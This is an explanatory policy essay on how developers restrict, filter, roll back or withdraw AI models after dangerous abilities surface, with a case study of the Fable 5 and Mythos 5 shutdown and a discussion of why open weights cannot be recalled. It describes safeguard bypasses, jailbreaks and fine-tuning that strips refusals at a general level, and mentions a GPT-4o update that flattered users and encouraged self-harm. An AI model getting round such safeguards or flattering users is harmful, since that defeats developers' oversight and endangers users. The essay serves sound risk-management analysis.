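A developer that learns of a dangerous ability after release can still change how people use the model, provided the model runs only on computers the developer controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the options for these closed-weight models. It addresses cases where tests before release missed a risk and cases where somebody later found a way to make the released model more capable. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe, with monitoring added. The times are rough estimates.

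| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Hours, but it catches misuse only once it has begun | Customers' privacy, extra computation |
| Filter requests and answers | Days to weeks | Harmless requests blocked |
| Limit users or tools | Minutes to hours, if the controls exist | Honest customers lose features |
| Go back to an earlier version | Hours to days | Everyone loses the improvements |
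| Withdraw the model | Hours | Customers' products stop working |

### Watching and filtering

Monitoring shows a developer whether anyone is using the new ability, and for what. It is most useful if the developer has kept records, because the developer can then search past conversations for signs of a newly discovered method. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Even so, the company would have no record of an attacker who had quietly used a method two months earlier and then stopped.

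A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer has to train the filter to recognise when the new ability is being used, so it takes longer to introduce than a change of settings. Requests made for attack and defence can also look alike, since a request to find a flaw in a program may come from a thief or from the program's owner. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

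A wider margin can block many more harmless requests. Suppose customers send a million requests a day about software, and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting that catches 99% of the attacks but wrongly blocks 5% of the other requests would stop nine more attacks and about 40,000 more harmless requests.

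The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability, so a new jailbreak could make it usable again.

### Limiting users and tools

Many missed abilities are discovered because someone gives the model a new tool, more tokens or some fine-tuning, and the developer may be able to take the same thing away. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. Programs that run the model as an agent used to stall after several minutes, but now they work, and some people use them for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later.

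AISI's hacking results suggest that such limits could matter, since the best models could handle much longer tasks with a larger token budget. But an attacker can spread the work over many accounts, or save notes and continue in a new session. The scaffold also runs on the attacker's own computer, where the developer can't change it. These limits will probably slow down a determined attacker, but they are less likely to stop one.

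A developer can restrict particular people's access only if it knows who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend preparing before anything goes wrong. A developer can reserve the right in customers' contracts to restrict the model, decide what would trigger a restriction, and list the customers who would keep their access.

### Rolling back and withdrawing

OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and then went back to the previous version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Outside evaluators had found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The problem was how the model tended to behave, so going back to the old version made sense.

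Returning to an earlier version of a model removes an ability only if that version lacked it. The earlier version should be safer if the ability came with the latest training, but it may have the same ability if a new scaffold revealed it. For example, once testers used a better procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 could find some of the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The developer therefore has to test the earlier version with the new method before relying on it.

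Withdrawing the model altogether avoids that problem but is the most disruptive option. Customers' products may stop working, and the customers may move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries people could die. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many people could build products on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many customers depend on it.

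### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest withdrawal so far shows how the process works, although it began with a bypassed safeguard rather than a newly discovered ability. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, as with Mythos Preview.

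*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with US officials on 11 June. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

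At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

Bringing the models back took much longer. Anthropic trained a new filter and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon researchers' report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies.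 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic already had hacking filters to adjust and a good idea of what it wanted them to block. A developer facing an ability that nobody had known about would first have to work out who might misuse it and how, so building a filter could take longer.

The shutdown also affected people outside the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Security specialists also lost a tool, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

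### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Dario Amodei refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the controls on the company's response to the warning. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further motive, which was that officials suspected a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which organisation or how officials knew. Anthropic told Semafor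 that the White House had not raised this with the company.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

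The comparison with weaker models shows that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the same bypass could have drawn more out of Fable 5, because a demonstration, like any other test result, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. This is the best argument for the government's caution, since a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's level of ability.

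Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and reports that government researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evidence of its own, so the public case for an emergency shutdown is weak. However, most of the technical evidence against that case comes from Anthropic, which lost its product.

The legal basis is also disputed. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, give Congress a written finding of harm within 48 hours, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. A commentary from the Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned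 the government's "voluntary" framework for advanced models into a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to rate bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A developer could rate a newly discovered ability the same way. A filter may be enough for an ability that helps with one kind of attack and needs weeks of expert prompting. Withdrawal is easier to justify if the ability works on the first try, helps with many kinds of attack and is already public.

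### Why nobody can recall open weights

None of these responses works reliably once people have downloaded the weights. The developer can't see how people use their copies or stop them from deleting any filter that came with the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it.

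Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from the website Hugging Face. OpenAI could ask the site to remove the files, which would make the model harder to obtain, but every existing copy would still work.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection once its weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. Researchers are trying to build models that resist this tampering. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues expect that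 enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so these methods can at most make tampering slow and expensive.

People also keep inventing better elicitation methods, and anyone can apply them to an old copy of an open model. An open model's safety buffer therefore has to cover all the methods invented while people use it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, and each year's new methods double a model's effective compute. A developer that retests a closed model every six months needs a buffer for half a year of new methods, a factor of about 1.4, so it could keep offering a model of up to about 71 units. If people will use an open model for five years, the buffer has to be a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and the limit falls to about 3 units.

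The doubling is an invented figure, and the real difference is smaller for two reasons. New methods may eventually add little to an old model. The old model may also stop being much help to attackers as outside defences improve and better models become available elsewhere. Nobody can say in advance whether either will happen before someone finds the dangerous method.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer discovering a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after publishing it and then trying to limit the damage. Of the cases already described, Kimi K3 comes closest, because the version Cognition trained from it was apparently better than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Nobody has reported any harm from that version, but Kimi K3's developer has no way to stop someone with enough money from training a similar one.

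Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

### What developers of open-weight models can still do

Most of the useful work has to come before release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus holds that a worst-case test of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that lower test scores should trigger extra caution for open-weight models, since the developer can't add safeguards after release.

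A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability from forming by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about biological threats, but it was ineffective in gpt-oss. Filtering may be even harder for hacking, because attackers need much of the same knowledge as programmers fixing bugs. Someone with the missing material could also teach it to the model after release.

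With staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. During this trial period, thousands of users look for unexpected abilities while the developer can still change its plans. How well this works depends on how long the trial lasts. Outsiders needed about four months to draw out new abilities from GPT-4o and about seven months for GPT-4 Turbo, so a two-month trial would have ended too early to reveal them. Users of a hosted model also can't fine-tune it as freely as someone who has the weights, so even a long trial would leave the risks from unrestricted fine-tuning untested.

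Waiting seven months is a lot to ask of a developer whose models appeal to people mainly because they are close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the gap at only several months.

If someone discovers the ability after the weights are public, the developer can keep the next version closed. This avoids giving attackers a stronger model with the same ability, although it does nothing about the copies already in circulation. The developer can also warn the people who would have to defend against misuse of the ability. If the ability is hacking, software companies can look for the flaws that the model finds and fix them before attackers use them. There may be no equally quick fix if the ability is helping people make biological weapons.

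The size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse for now, because few people have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at one byte per weight it needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 35 specialised 80-gigabyte chips. Tse and colleagues therefore think well-resourced attackers are the main concern with the largest open models. Most other people would have to use a company that hosts the model, and that company could monitor them or stop offering it. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper and developers build smaller models with the same abilities.

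### Do the benefits of open weights make up for this?

Supporters of open weights argue that more people can examine an open model, so someone is likely to find a hidden ability sooner. Tse and colleagues mention researchers, regulators and companies that build on the model as possible examiners. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models. Some tests require the weights, including unrestricted fine-tuning and studies of what happens inside the network. Defenders can also run an open model on their own computers to look for flaws in their software, without depending on a company or a government that might cut them off, as happened when Fable 5's users lost access overnight.

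Finding an ability early is less valuable if nobody can then restrict it, and attackers read the same publications as defenders. Early discovery helps more when defenders can respond quickly, as they often can with software, than when a defence takes years to build. Lessons from an open model can also help protect later models, including closed ones. These benefits are a good reason to release a model openly if its worst-case tests leave a wide safety margin, but a much weaker reason if the margin is narrow.

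Another reply is that closed weights can be stolen, and the developer has no more control over stolen copies than over published ones. The danger could even be greater, because the developer may have relied on filters that thieves can skip. But theft may never happen, and thieves have reasons to keep a valuable model to themselves, whereas publication gives it to everyone at once. The argument supports better security for closed models more than it supports publishing them.

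Closed weights don't guarantee safety. Researchers also removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues from this that restricting open weights misses the real problem. But the developer of a closed model can switch off its fine-tuning service when it learns that people can use it to remove safeguards.

Open and closed models also affect each other. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of well-guarded closed models can be used to make open ones more capable, including at harmful tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Withdrawing a closed model may therefore help only until an open one can do the same things. A delay of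 several months can still be useful if people use it to repair software or build other defences.

### Which surprises are worse for each kind of release?

For closed-weight models, abilities that appear with scale are a harder problem than abilities that tests missed. Companies that keep their weights closed train most of the strongest models, so they are likely to encounter such an ability first. It can cause harm during training or internal use, before there is a release to restrict. If users find a missed ability after release, the company can filter or limit its use, or withdraw the model, although some harm may occur before the company notices.

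For open-weight models, missed abilities are worse than abilities that appear with scale. An ability that came with a larger training run is already present when the developer tests the finished model, so a good test can find it while the developer can still keep the weights private. Closed models have often shown the same ability some months earlier, which tells the developer what to test for. The developer is unlikely to get such a warning about an elicitation method that someone invents two years after release, and by then it can't protect any of the copies. An open-weight developer that skips the tests loses the chance to find abilities that came with scale before release, and it can't take back either kind of ability afterward.
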